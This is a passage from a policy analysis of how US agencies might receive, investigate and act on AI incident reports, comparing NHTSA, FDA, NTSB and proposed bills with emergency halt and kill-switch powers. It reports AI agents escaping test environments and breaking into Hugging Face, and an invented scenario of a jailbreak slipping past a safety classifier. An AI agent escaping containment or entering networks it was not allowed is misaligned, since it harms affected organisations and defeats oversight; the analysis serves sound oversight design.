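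WannaCry also weakens the argument that reports are safest with security agencies, as does a breach at CISA. In January 2024 hackers got into the system where the agency kept chemical plants' security plans, although it found no evidence that they had taken anything.

People who favor security agencies can argue that Congress could limit the agencies' secrecy. The government already has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, which includes civilian departments and is supposed to favor disclosure in most cases. Congress could go further by banning agencies from using a flaw they learned about from an incident report until the developer has had a chance to fix it, and by requiring an unclassified warning to other developers within a day or two. These rules would help, but outsiders would have difficulty checking whether an intelligence agency was following them.

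### Limits on domestic roles

American law limits the role of intelligence and military agencies in domestic policing. The CIA has no police or subpoena powers, and the armed forces generally may not enforce civilian law. Other rules restrict what the NSA can collect about Americans. These limits exist because agencies abused their powers, including by spying on civil rights leaders and antiwar activists.

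An intelligence agency wouldn't break these rules by receiving a report that a company chooses to send. But investigating an incident may require demanding logs, questioning engineers or searching a data center, and an intelligence agency is the wrong body to do that to an American company. The logs may also contain customers' private conversations with the model. Foreign customers in particular might stop using a product if an escape by its AI agent could lead to the NSA receiving their messages.

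CISA avoids most of this problem because it is a civilian agency that does not collect foreign intelligence. Congress could let CISA or Commerce hold the logs and give the intelligence agencies only the technical details they need, without customers' messages. The Director of National Intelligence could still coordinate the government's response to a theft, which is closer to that office's usual work than running a reporting system for private companies.

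### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It therefore needs the models whose failures Michael's process is meant to reveal. If a report suggested a serious fault in a model on military networks, colleagues might press the official who received the report to keep the model running.

The companies have their own reasons to worry. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Michael was one of the Pentagon's main representatives in that dispute, and Anthropic is now supposed to report its worst failures through a system he designs. He may run it fairly, but a company in that position will probably have its lawyers check every word of its reports, which a reporting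 system should try to avoid.

Ferguson's role in leading the task force makes this worse. According to Stan, Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from their test environments. A frank report to the task force could therefore reach an official who is building a case against the company that filed it.

Still, the Pentagon depends on the AI products it buys, so it has a strong interest in learning their faults, arguably stronger than that of a department whose job is to promote exports. The armed forces also know how to get honest accounts of failures. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force usually runs a confidential safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses that it won't use their statements to punish them, and a separate investigation for legal purposes and the public. Michael could copy that arrangement, but he would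 need to keep the office that reads the reports apart from the officials who award contracts, and the task force would need to keep the reports away from Ferguson's investigators. Without a law, though, companies would have only the administration's word that the separation would last.

### What a later administration can end

Trump created the task force by announcement, and he or his successor could end it the same way. Homeland Security has already lost a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden set up by executive order in 2021. The board investigated major hacks and published its findings. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American phone networks.

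Laws can also be temporary or slow to take effect. The chemical plant program expired even though it was based on a statute, and CIRCIA has been law for more than four years without producing any required reports. The task force gave its instruction within a week of its creation, and developers may well have disclosed more because of it. In the months before Congress acts, an informal system is better than none.

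Relying on it for longer would be a mistake, because learning from incidents takes years of comparable reports, and a new administration might not even keep the old ones in usable form. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, told two House subcommittees that Congress needs to strengthen the country's institutions for dealing with cyber threats (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).

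Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organization might outlast the administration. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. That body works largely because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it and lets it fine them or bar them from the business. Without such a law, an AI organization could only revoke a company's membership, and the company could keep training models.

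The security agencies would probably be most useful as specialists that the civilian agency receiving reports must consult. A law could require Commerce to pass every report to CISA within an hour or so, and to alert the NSA immediately if someone has stolen model weights or a foreign government may be involved. CISA's operations center could also take incident calls at night, at least until Commerce had enough staff to do so.

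## Sector regulators and shared reporting systems

Congress could also leave AI incidents to the agencies that already regulate the fields where they happen. Under this sector approach, bank supervisors such as New York's financial regulator would handle faulty lending software, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle faulty software for reading X-rays. Britain has based its AI policy on this approach. In the United States, industry groups have urged the FDA to oversee AI-enabled devices with the tools it already has, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

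Two U.S. agencies have received mandatory reports about AI systems for years, so the sector approach has a track record that the proposals for Commerce and Energy lack.

### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. In June 2021 it ordered carmakers and self-driving companies to report certain crashes. It could do this without new legislation because an existing law lets it demand reports from anyone "by general or special order", according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order now names 106 companies.

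It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The expected volumes come from NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| System in use | What triggers a report | Deadline | Expected reports a year |
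|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving | Other crashes with property damage, except minor ones in which another vehicle hit the automated one | 15th of the next month | 2,615 |
| Driver assistance | The same events as in the first row, except a tow-away | 5 days | 3,704 |
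| Either | Important new information about a reported crash | 15th of the next month | 445 |

NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours, which costs the industry roughly $2.4 million a year, or $250 a report. Reports of escaped AI agents would take much longer to write, but there would be far fewer of them, so cost is a weak argument against requiring them.

The deadline runs from "notice", which a company has once it hears an allegation of a reportable crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified it. This is a stricter starting point than any in the American AI laws and bills. It works because a crash is easy to recognize. A similar rule might suit a complaint that an AI agent had entered someone's network, but it would be hard to apply to deception because people accuse chatbots of lying every day.

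In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, which had required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. Companies had objected that this meant having staff available on weekends and holidays. The agency conceded that its own follow-up often didn't begin for several days, and that most companies got in touch immediately about noteworthy crashes anyway. The 24-hour notices in the AI laws could prove equally pointless if nobody is ready to act on them. But early warning is more useful for AI, because an escaped agent may still be running, whereas a crash is over in seconds.

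The same amendment stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that led only to a tow-away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argued that the department should have strengthened the program instead.

NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. In July 2026, the agency's head told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Crash reports alone would rarely reveal this problem, because a car that blocks a fire engine usually hits nothing. The administration is working on new safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps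 in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)).

### What NHTSA does with the reports

In a recent case, the system worked more or less as intended. Avride runs self-driving test cars in Texas, some on Uber's platform. Its crash reports described cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for obstacles. NHTSA watched videos of the crashes and opened an investigation on May 6, 2026. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) lists 16 crashes, all with a human operator in the driver's seat, and one alleged minor injury.

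In late June the agency sent Avride detailed questions. The company reassessed its crashes together with its near-miss records, and on August 19 it recalled the software in all 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), acknowledges that the cars could swerve with too little warning for the operator to intervene. The filing lists 21 incidents, while NHTSA had counted 16.

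Avride finished installing the main fix on April 27, nine days before the investigation began. The recall therefore mostly confirmed a repair the company had already made, but it also put the defect and its cause on the public record, where competitors can read about them. The recall came three and a half months after the investigation opened, which is quick for NHTSA but slow for software that a company updates every few weeks.

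The reports also let researchers look for patterns across companies. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 separate crashes. Comparing companies is harder, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of miles their cars drive. NHTSA also warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company with excellent data recording may appear more dangerous than one that learns of crashes only when customers complain. California does collect mileage from companies that test there, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used it to calculate collision rates. An AI law could require similar data, such as the number of hours a developer's agents ran.

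Regulators need to check that companies meet reporting deadlines, even when the deadlines are clear. In August 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of Tesla (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

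The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed a sample of NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that the agency routinely failed to finish them on time, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*. DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) made 12 recommendations. Staff cuts have probably made the delays worse. Senator Maria Cantwell said the agency had lost a quarter of its employees and that its automation office had at one point shrunk to four people (Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*).

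### Reports on medical devices

The FDA's system is older and much larger. When a manufacturer learns that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report this, generally within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA therefore requires reports of near misses only when the potential harm is serious, an approach that would also suit AI agents. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that health workers and patients may file reports but don't have to.

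The FDA received nearly 1.5 million device reports in 2017, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Awash In Adverse Events* (2018). The trade site MedDeviceGuide counted 14.4 million records for 2020 through 2025, or more than 6,000 a day, although a report on several devices creates several records. No agency could investigate every report, so they mainly help officials notice clusters.

Some of those clusters lead to action. The FDA issued 125 safety communications about devices in 2025. Its list of the most serious recalls and early alerts had 111 entries that year, and the number of recalls in the most serious class had increased by 232% since 2020, according to RAPS's *FDA sees uptick in class I recalls in 2025*. An FDA official said that she didn't like these numbers but that the agency was happy companies were finding and reporting the problems themselves.

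AI-enabled devices are a small part of this. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study that found companies had recalled 43 of 903 such devices. It also cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, in which 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses. These figures can't show how often the devices fail, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported.

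The reports also tend to omit the most important information about AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 through 2023. Some columns in the database were empty, and many entries were vague or misleading. None covered the risks from a model's training data. The coding scheme used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has 27 broad categories of device problem, and a single category covers both AI and all other software.

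One problem with the FDA's reporting system is that it is built around devices that break on a particular day. If an AI model misses slightly more tumors in one group of patients than in another, each missed tumor looks like an ordinary mistake, and no single doctor sees the pattern. According to RAPS, the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update the system for AI.

### Where general-purpose models don't fit

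Both agencies do best when the harm is familiar. Their staff can recognize a dangerous lane change or a failed heart monitor and get the product fixed. A new AI office would need years to learn as much about cars or hospitals, and duplicating that expertise would be wasteful.

General-purpose models are different because many products can share one fault. Suppose a device maker, a bank and a trucking company all use a model that, after an update, sometimes includes made-up figures in its summaries of long documents. The device maker might report a malfunction to the FDA, the bank might tell its supervisor and the trucking company might tell nobody. Each regulator would see one error in one product and have little reason to suspect the model. Even if the FDA did suspect it, the agency has authority over the device and usually couldn't order the developer to retrain the model.

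The FDA's authority also depends on what a product is for. A chatbot sold for general conversation usually isn't a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

Sector-based reporting works worst for incidents inside a developer's own laboratory, because they belong to no sector. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither company had an equivalent of NHTSA to report to. A purely sector-based system would therefore not cover the frontier-model incidents that worry people most.

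### The gap in Britain's approach

The British government asked its existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 policy paper for a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, supported this approach but argued that it needed an incident reporting system to work. Some regulators would collect some reports, but the government's technology department would have no central, up-to-date picture. The paper identified four kinds of incident that the department could miss:

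- failures in highly capable general models, including agents that pursue the wrong goals
- errors in the government's own AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists

Shaffer Shane recommended starting with the government's own systems, because ministers could require reports on those without persuading any company. The recommendations also called for the department to ask regulators where the worst gaps were and to build its own capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database.

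Several later changes have strengthened oversight in individual sectors. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to report most types of serious incident within 15 days. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring into force in stages, provides for inspectors who investigate self-driving incidents without assigning blame. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 would require essential services and some of their suppliers to notify their regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre.

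None of these measures clearly requires a frontier developer to report an agent that escaped from a test. Britain has a central body with the right expertise, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), but the government set it up to research and test models, without a regulator's power to demand reports. The first gap on the list therefore seems largely unchanged since 2024, although the cybersecurity bill shows that Britain is willing to have companies report to both a sector regulator and a central body.

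### A common form or a forwarding office

A shared reporting system would connect the sector regulators without replacing them. In one design, a company fills in a single form that goes to every agency with jurisdiction over the incident. This is fairly cheap and makes the data comparable. For AI, the most important field would be the name and version of the underlying model. Someone could use it to discover that the device maker, the bank and the trucking company in the example above had the same problem. The weakness is that each agency may assume another is handling the incident.

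In the other design, a central office receives every report and forwards it, as the Coast Guard's National Response Center does. The company makes one call, and the office knows which agencies have received each report. The Coast Guard's center can forward a report of a derailment without rail expertise, but an AI office would need technical staff because it may not be able to tell from the first call whether the cause is a hospital's settings, a hacker or the model itself.

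CSET proposes a federal framework with elements of both. A central authority would set minimum requirements and a standard way to classify incidents, and each agency would adapt them to its field. Reports would come through three channels:

- compulsory reports from companies, for incidents that regulations define
- voluntary reports from people and groups with no duty to file
- citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organizations

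The argument for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting is that none is sufficient alone. CSET found that relying on voluntary reports in health care left incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare. Mandatory reports depend on companies' honesty and may miss incidents if the definition is too narrow. NHTSA uses police reports, news stories and consumer complaints partly to check that companies are reporting what they should, and citizen reports could provide the same check for AI.

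Citizen reports will probably be the hardest to get. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% had told the manufacturer and only 10% had told a government agency. A government web form would therefore miss most of what users notice. Requiring companies that sell AI services to pass on serious complaints to both the developer and the central office would help.

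### Duplicate reports

Several reporting channels will produce multiple reports of the same incident. NHTSA used to require a report from every company involved in a crash, but found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. Since 2025, only one company has to report, unless another has materially different information.

Data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife support the opposite conclusion. In the study that Wei and Heim cite, about half of the reports from air traffic staff covered collisions that someone else had also reported, and those duplicates added useful details.

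A second report on an incident is probably more useful when it comes from someone with different information. A carmaker and its software supplier often work from the same data, while an air traffic controller sees things that the pilot doesn't. For AI incidents, a report from a cloud company that holds the same logs as the developer may add little, but the law should keep requiring one from a hospital whose network the agent entered, because it could add a lot.

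Officials then have to recognize that the two reports describe one event. NHTSA labels matching reports with a shared number, but this can fail if a company leaves out or mistypes the vehicle's identification number. AI agents have no standard identifier like this. The central office could issue an incident number when the first notice arrives, and the developer could pass it on to everyone affected.

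### Who leads when duties overlap

If a general-purpose AI agent disrupts a clinic's computers and a medical device stops working, the FDA, CISA and a new AI office could all have authority to investigate. Each might wait for the others to act, or all three might question the same engineers in the same week. The European Union faces a similar problem among its national authorities.

The agency that can get the cause fixed should lead. If a clinic gave an AI agent a password it should not have had, health regulators should lead. If the model failed to follow its instructions, the AI office should lead, because other customers are running the same model. Nobody will know the cause on the first day, so the law needs a default. The AI office seems the better choice when a frontier model is involved, since a fault in the model could affect every sector at once. Once it has ruled out a model fault,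 it should hand the case to the sector regulator. In the meantime, the FDA should remain free to pull a dangerous device off the market.

Agencies seldom settle such questions well by themselves. Some states require their own crash reports for automated vehicles, and NHTSA has said it is not inclined to change its rules to avoid conflicts with theirs, but encourages the states to align with the federal requirements. That may be reasonable for a federal agency dealing with states, but two federal agencies could each decline to change their rules, and companies would have to follow both sets. Congress could prevent this by naming the default lead agency in the law and requiring the agencies to agree on a common form before the reporting duty begins.

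## Who may investigate and who may stop a model

An agency can lead the response to an AI incident and still have little power over the company involved. It may need powers to find the cause, order a correction or halt the model, and the law has to grant each one separately.

Aviation regulators used all three after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 near Portland, Oregon, on January 5, 2024. The FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day, and less than three weeks later it approved an inspection that each plane had to pass before flying again. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in February that four bolts had been missing, and finished its investigation in the summer of 2025. The FAA had grounded the planes long before investigators could fully explain the accident. AI incidents will probably follow the same order, so a law that makes officials prove the cause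 before halting a model would rarely be useful in an emergency.

### How the accident board works

The NTSB began inside the Transportation Department. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because it often has to criticize that department in its investigations. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board's independence weakened after President Trump dismissed its vice chair in 2025 and the Supreme Court later ended removal protections for such officials, but only Congress can abolish the board.

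After a major crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board sends an on-call team to the site within hours. The team can inspect the wreckage, take records and subpoena witnesses. The board also invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to join as "parties". They may send engineers but not lawyers, and they contribute expertise while the board writes the conclusions. The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or two.

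The board's final report gives a probable cause and makes recommendations, but the board can't fine anyone or order a repair. The Transportation Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations made to the department and explain any refusal, which makes them awkward to ignore. Ortega cites the reinforced cockpit doors that the FAA required after the September 11 attacks as an example of the regulator, not the board, turning lessons into rules.

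But subpoenas have limits. In March 2024 the board's chair told senators that Boeing had not produced records of the work on the missing bolts, and Boeing said it could find none. An AI investigator would depend even more on the company. Crash investigators can examine the wreckage themselves, whereas an AI developer holds the logs, the model and usually the only computers set up to run it. An AI board would therefore need the right to test the model as well as to obtain documents.

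### The board for cyberattacks

The Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 in an attempt to copy the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for computer systems. The board, which the department no longer has, had federal officials and private security experts as part-time members.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, from April 2024, examined an intrusion at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had stolen a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge credentials for the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft's president later accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

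The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account of how the hackers obtained the key. The company had published a likely explanation in September 2023. It told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. This is a good argument for outside investigation of AI incidents, because a developer's first explanation may also be a guess that the company is slow to correct.

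Yet the board could investigate Microsoft only because Microsoft cooperated. It had no subpoena power, and Congress didn't act on a 2023 request from Homeland Security to grant that power and establish the board in law. The board also had little control over its agenda. In the order creating it, President Biden told it to start with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead and never produced a SolarWinds report. Several members worked for Microsoft's competitors, which made conflicts of interest hard to avoid.

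The board had no statute to protect it either, so a departmental memo was enough to end its members' appointments in January 2025.

An AI board would have the same trouble with conflicts of interest, and probably more of it. Many of the people who can determine why a frontier model misbehaved work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. A small permanent staff could handle the few serious incidents each year and borrow engineers from companies that weren't involved, as long as those engineers couldn't take a competitor's secrets back to their employers. The NTSB's party system would also help because it would bring in the developer's own staff, who know the model best. But that system works only if the board has enough experts of its own to notice when a party's explanation is wrong.

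### Moran's subpoenas and FRONTIER's lack of them

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, as he filed it in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would let the Secretary of Commerce demand records, take sworn testimony, issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, even abroad where the law allows. The Secretary could use these powers only to enforce the bill's own requirements, which are mostly about reporting. Any records or testimony demanded would have to be relevant to whether a company complied.

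If a developer reports an escape on the fourth day, completes the form and sends updates as it learns more, the Secretary would have no obvious basis for demanding the training records that might explain why the agent tried to escape.

A determined Secretary might get around this. Reports must include known or suspected causes, so the Secretary could question engineers to check whether the company knew more than it reported. The company could object that the Secretary was really investigating the incident, not auditing the report, and a court might agree. The bill also lets the Secretary "require corrective action", but its only example is producing omitted records, which suggests that the power is meant for correcting reports rather than models. Congress could fix both problems by extending these powers to the causes of a reported incident.

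The FRONTIER bill's July text gives investigators even less help. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer, but the incident provisions include no subpoena power and no express right to ask follow-up questions. The US Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the reporting rules and get documents through the court, but can't use this route against a company that reports properly.

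Companies in the bill's top tier must give a licensed outside assessor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. After an incident, the assessor, which is paid by the developer, might know much more than the government does. It has to report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, which is useful for supervision but slow for an investigation.

### Ortega's third phase

Ortega would give a government agency far more power. His proposal has three phases. The national security case and the 24-hour notice belong to the first two. In the third, which he calls "hardening defenses", the agency may investigate the cause of an incident and then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness it finds.

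He illustrates this with an invented attack on an electricity grid:

1. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write convincing fake emails to grid employees. Six hours later it calls the agency, which warns the grid operator.
2. Twenty days after that, with the danger over, the agency opens an investigation. It obtains the attacker's complete exchanges with the model, including the model's written reasoning.
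3. The agency finds that a new jailbreak got past the classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. By varying the attacker's prompts and watching the probabilities the main model assigns to each possible next word, it works out which parts of the prompts mattered.
4. It turns the results into a set of tests and requires developers to run them before release. Developers whose national security cases had ignored this kind of attack must also revise them.

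The last step is the most valuable because an order to one company does nothing about a competitor with the same weakness. Neither Moran's bill nor FRONTIER's July text offers a quick way to reach the whole industry. FRONTIER's Under Secretary could update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but only by proposing a rule and taking comments.

Requiring a test is also wiser than requiring a particular repair, because developers build their safeguards differently and a repair that suits one company's classifier may be useless to another. However, the agency would have to send every developer working attack prompts for the test, and one leak would give those prompts to attackers.

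Real regulators also move more slowly than Ortega's example suggests. He points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can both investigate incidents and change the rules. But after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the commission took until 1980 to issue new fire safety rules. An AI agency would have to act within weeks, and Ortega leaves open whether the government has the technical staff to do that.

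### Orders to fix a fault

Most AI incidents will be too serious to leave to the developer's discretion but not nearly serious enough to justify halting a model. If an agent broke into a clinic's network through a route that the developer still hadn't closed, officials would want to order the developer to close it within a week, and perhaps to run fewer agents until then.

FRONTIER's July text has no simple way to do this. However, it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce that duty. If a company promises in its framework that agents will have no open route to the internet, a judge could order it to keep the promise. But this approach gives companies a reason to promise little, and it doesn't cover developers in the lowest tier, which don't need a framework.

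Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would add corrective orders, which may be its most useful change to the enforcement powers. Regulators need these orders far more often than they need a shutdown. Without them, regulators must either overreact or do nothing, and they will usually do nothing.

The FAA's airworthiness directives are a good model for such orders. A directive identifies an unsafe condition, describes the repair and sets a deadline, and it applies to every aircraft of the same type, whoever owns it. An AI version could apply to every developer that uses a faulty sandbox tool. Like the FAA's directives, it should also let companies propose other repairs that work equally well, because their engineers will often know a better one.

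### FRONTIER's emergency order

The July text of FRONTIER in the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the most detailed power to halt a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. An order could be narrow, such as one that blocks a single feature or allows use only with certain safeguards.

The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of mass casualties or enormous damage. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A model with weak safeguards that could help a novice make a biological weapon might qualify even if nobody was planning an attack. But a court might read "imminent" to require that a disaster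 be close, and by then a halt might come too late. Congress should clarify which meaning it intends.

An order normally comes in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there isn't time, the order can come first. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. If the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, the deadlines are as follows:

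| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after the final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

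At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. If the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. This deadline protects companies from a temporary order that drags on, but an understaffed office could lose control of a dangerous model by missing it.

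The Secretary must lift an order as soon as the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a company's request to lift one. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days of its issue. The public sees only final orders, with redactions, so a model could be unavailable for six weeks without any official explanation.

A company can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order is issued, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. After the final order, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that generally favors the government. If a developer earning $20 billion a year had to stop all its sales for 45 days, it would lose about $2.5 billion before a judge considered whether the order was justified.

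Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. The same developer makes about $55 million a day in sales and could pay the fine out of that. The criminal penalties are a better deterrent, since anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could spend up to ten years in prison.

Under the bill, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a company can't evade the order by renaming the model. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them. It can't stop a copy that a thief is running abroad or one that people downloaded lawfully before the order. Stopping those copies requires police, cloud companies and sometimes the military.

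A more basic weakness is that the Secretary needs facts to justify an order, and the July text gives the government few ways to get them. According to Representative Trahan's office, the bill requires licensed assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. That seems a long time to allow for reporting an imminent risk, and only the top tier of developers must have such an assessor. If a smaller company files an alarming incident report, the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to pass it on to the Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists consultation on emergency orders among the Under Secretary's duties, but the Secretary can ignore the advice.

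### Lieu's kill switch and Anthropic's court

Under Representative Ted Lieu's bill, Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. Moran is a co-sponsor, so he supports both a reporting duty run by Commerce and a shutdown power run by Homeland Security.

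Lieu's bill would also require the most powerful models to have a kill switch, with fines of up to $2 million a day for companies that don't comply. This would fill a gap in FRONTIER, which lets the Secretary order a halt but doesn't expressly require a company to be able to carry one out. A developer running thousands of agents across several cloud providers may have difficulty stopping them all unless it has prepared.

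CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Since CISA has spent more than four years on its cyber reporting rule, Congress might want to make some of those decisions in the bill itself.

The two bills would also conflict. FRONTIER makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws can't authorize such a restriction unless they expressly refer to FRONTIER's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security might have to argue that an escaped model was dangerous enough to shut down but didn't threaten a catastrophe.

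The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 show why the exclusivity clause is needed. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, Roll Call reports. The department lifted the controls later that month. In effect, the government had used a trade rule to take two leading models off the market without the hearing or time limit that FRONTIER would require.

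Commenting soon afterward on the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that the episode showed the need for a transparent and legally sound way to deal with such risks. It called the draft the best attempt so far but not yet good enough to pass. FRONTIER's clause might still not prevent a repeat, because officials could say they were acting on an ordinary national security concern rather than an imminent catastrophe.

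Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has obvious reasons to prefer this, having lost two products to a sudden order. But the idea also has merit beyond the company's interests, because a judge doesn't answer to the President and has no stake in promoting or punishing a particular developer.

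Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order can last up to 14 days before any extension. Evidence is the bigger problem. On the first night of an incident, the government may have only a short notice from the developer and a few alarming logs, and a judge with no technical staff could reasonably refuse to shut down a major product on that basis. A court-first rule would therefore need strong investigative powers and a lower standard of proof for the first few days than for a long suspension.

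### Should the agency that receives reports be able to halt a model?

The main argument for letting one office both investigate and stop a model is that it saves time. The staff who read the first report know what the agent did, which engineer to call and what the company has already tried. If they have to convince another department to act, they may lose a day, and a capable agent can do a lot of damage in that time. A company is also more likely to answer a 3 a.m. call from an office that can stop its model.

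The argument against letting one office both investigate and stop a model is that companies will report less to an office that can shut them down. An office that halts a model and later finds that the danger was small also has a reason to overstate the danger. This problem is worse under the FRONTIER bill, because the Secretary issues the order and then either decides whether it was justified or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing. Federal law bars an agency's investigators from helping decide the case in a formal hearing, but the bill doesn't clearly require a formal hearing.

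The worry that emergency halts would discourage frank reports is reasonable but probably overstated. Hardly any incident would come near FRONTIER's threshold, so an engineer who reports a leaky sandbox has little reason to fear a shutdown. Fines and corrective orders are more likely to discourage frank reports, since they could follow from ordinary incidents.

Nuclear regulation provides some evidence that one agency can do both jobs. The NRC receives incident reports, investigates and can close a plant. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Even though the NRC has this power, plants still report events that hurt nobody. Ortega describes a 2024 notice about a backup containment structure that had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

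The NRC backs up companies' candor with precise reporting triggers and, since the Three Mile Island accident, at least two inspectors stationed at every plant. A company takes a large risk if it hides an event from inspectors who work on site. No AI law or bill discussed here places government inspectors inside a developer, so an AI agency would rely much more on what companies chose to report.

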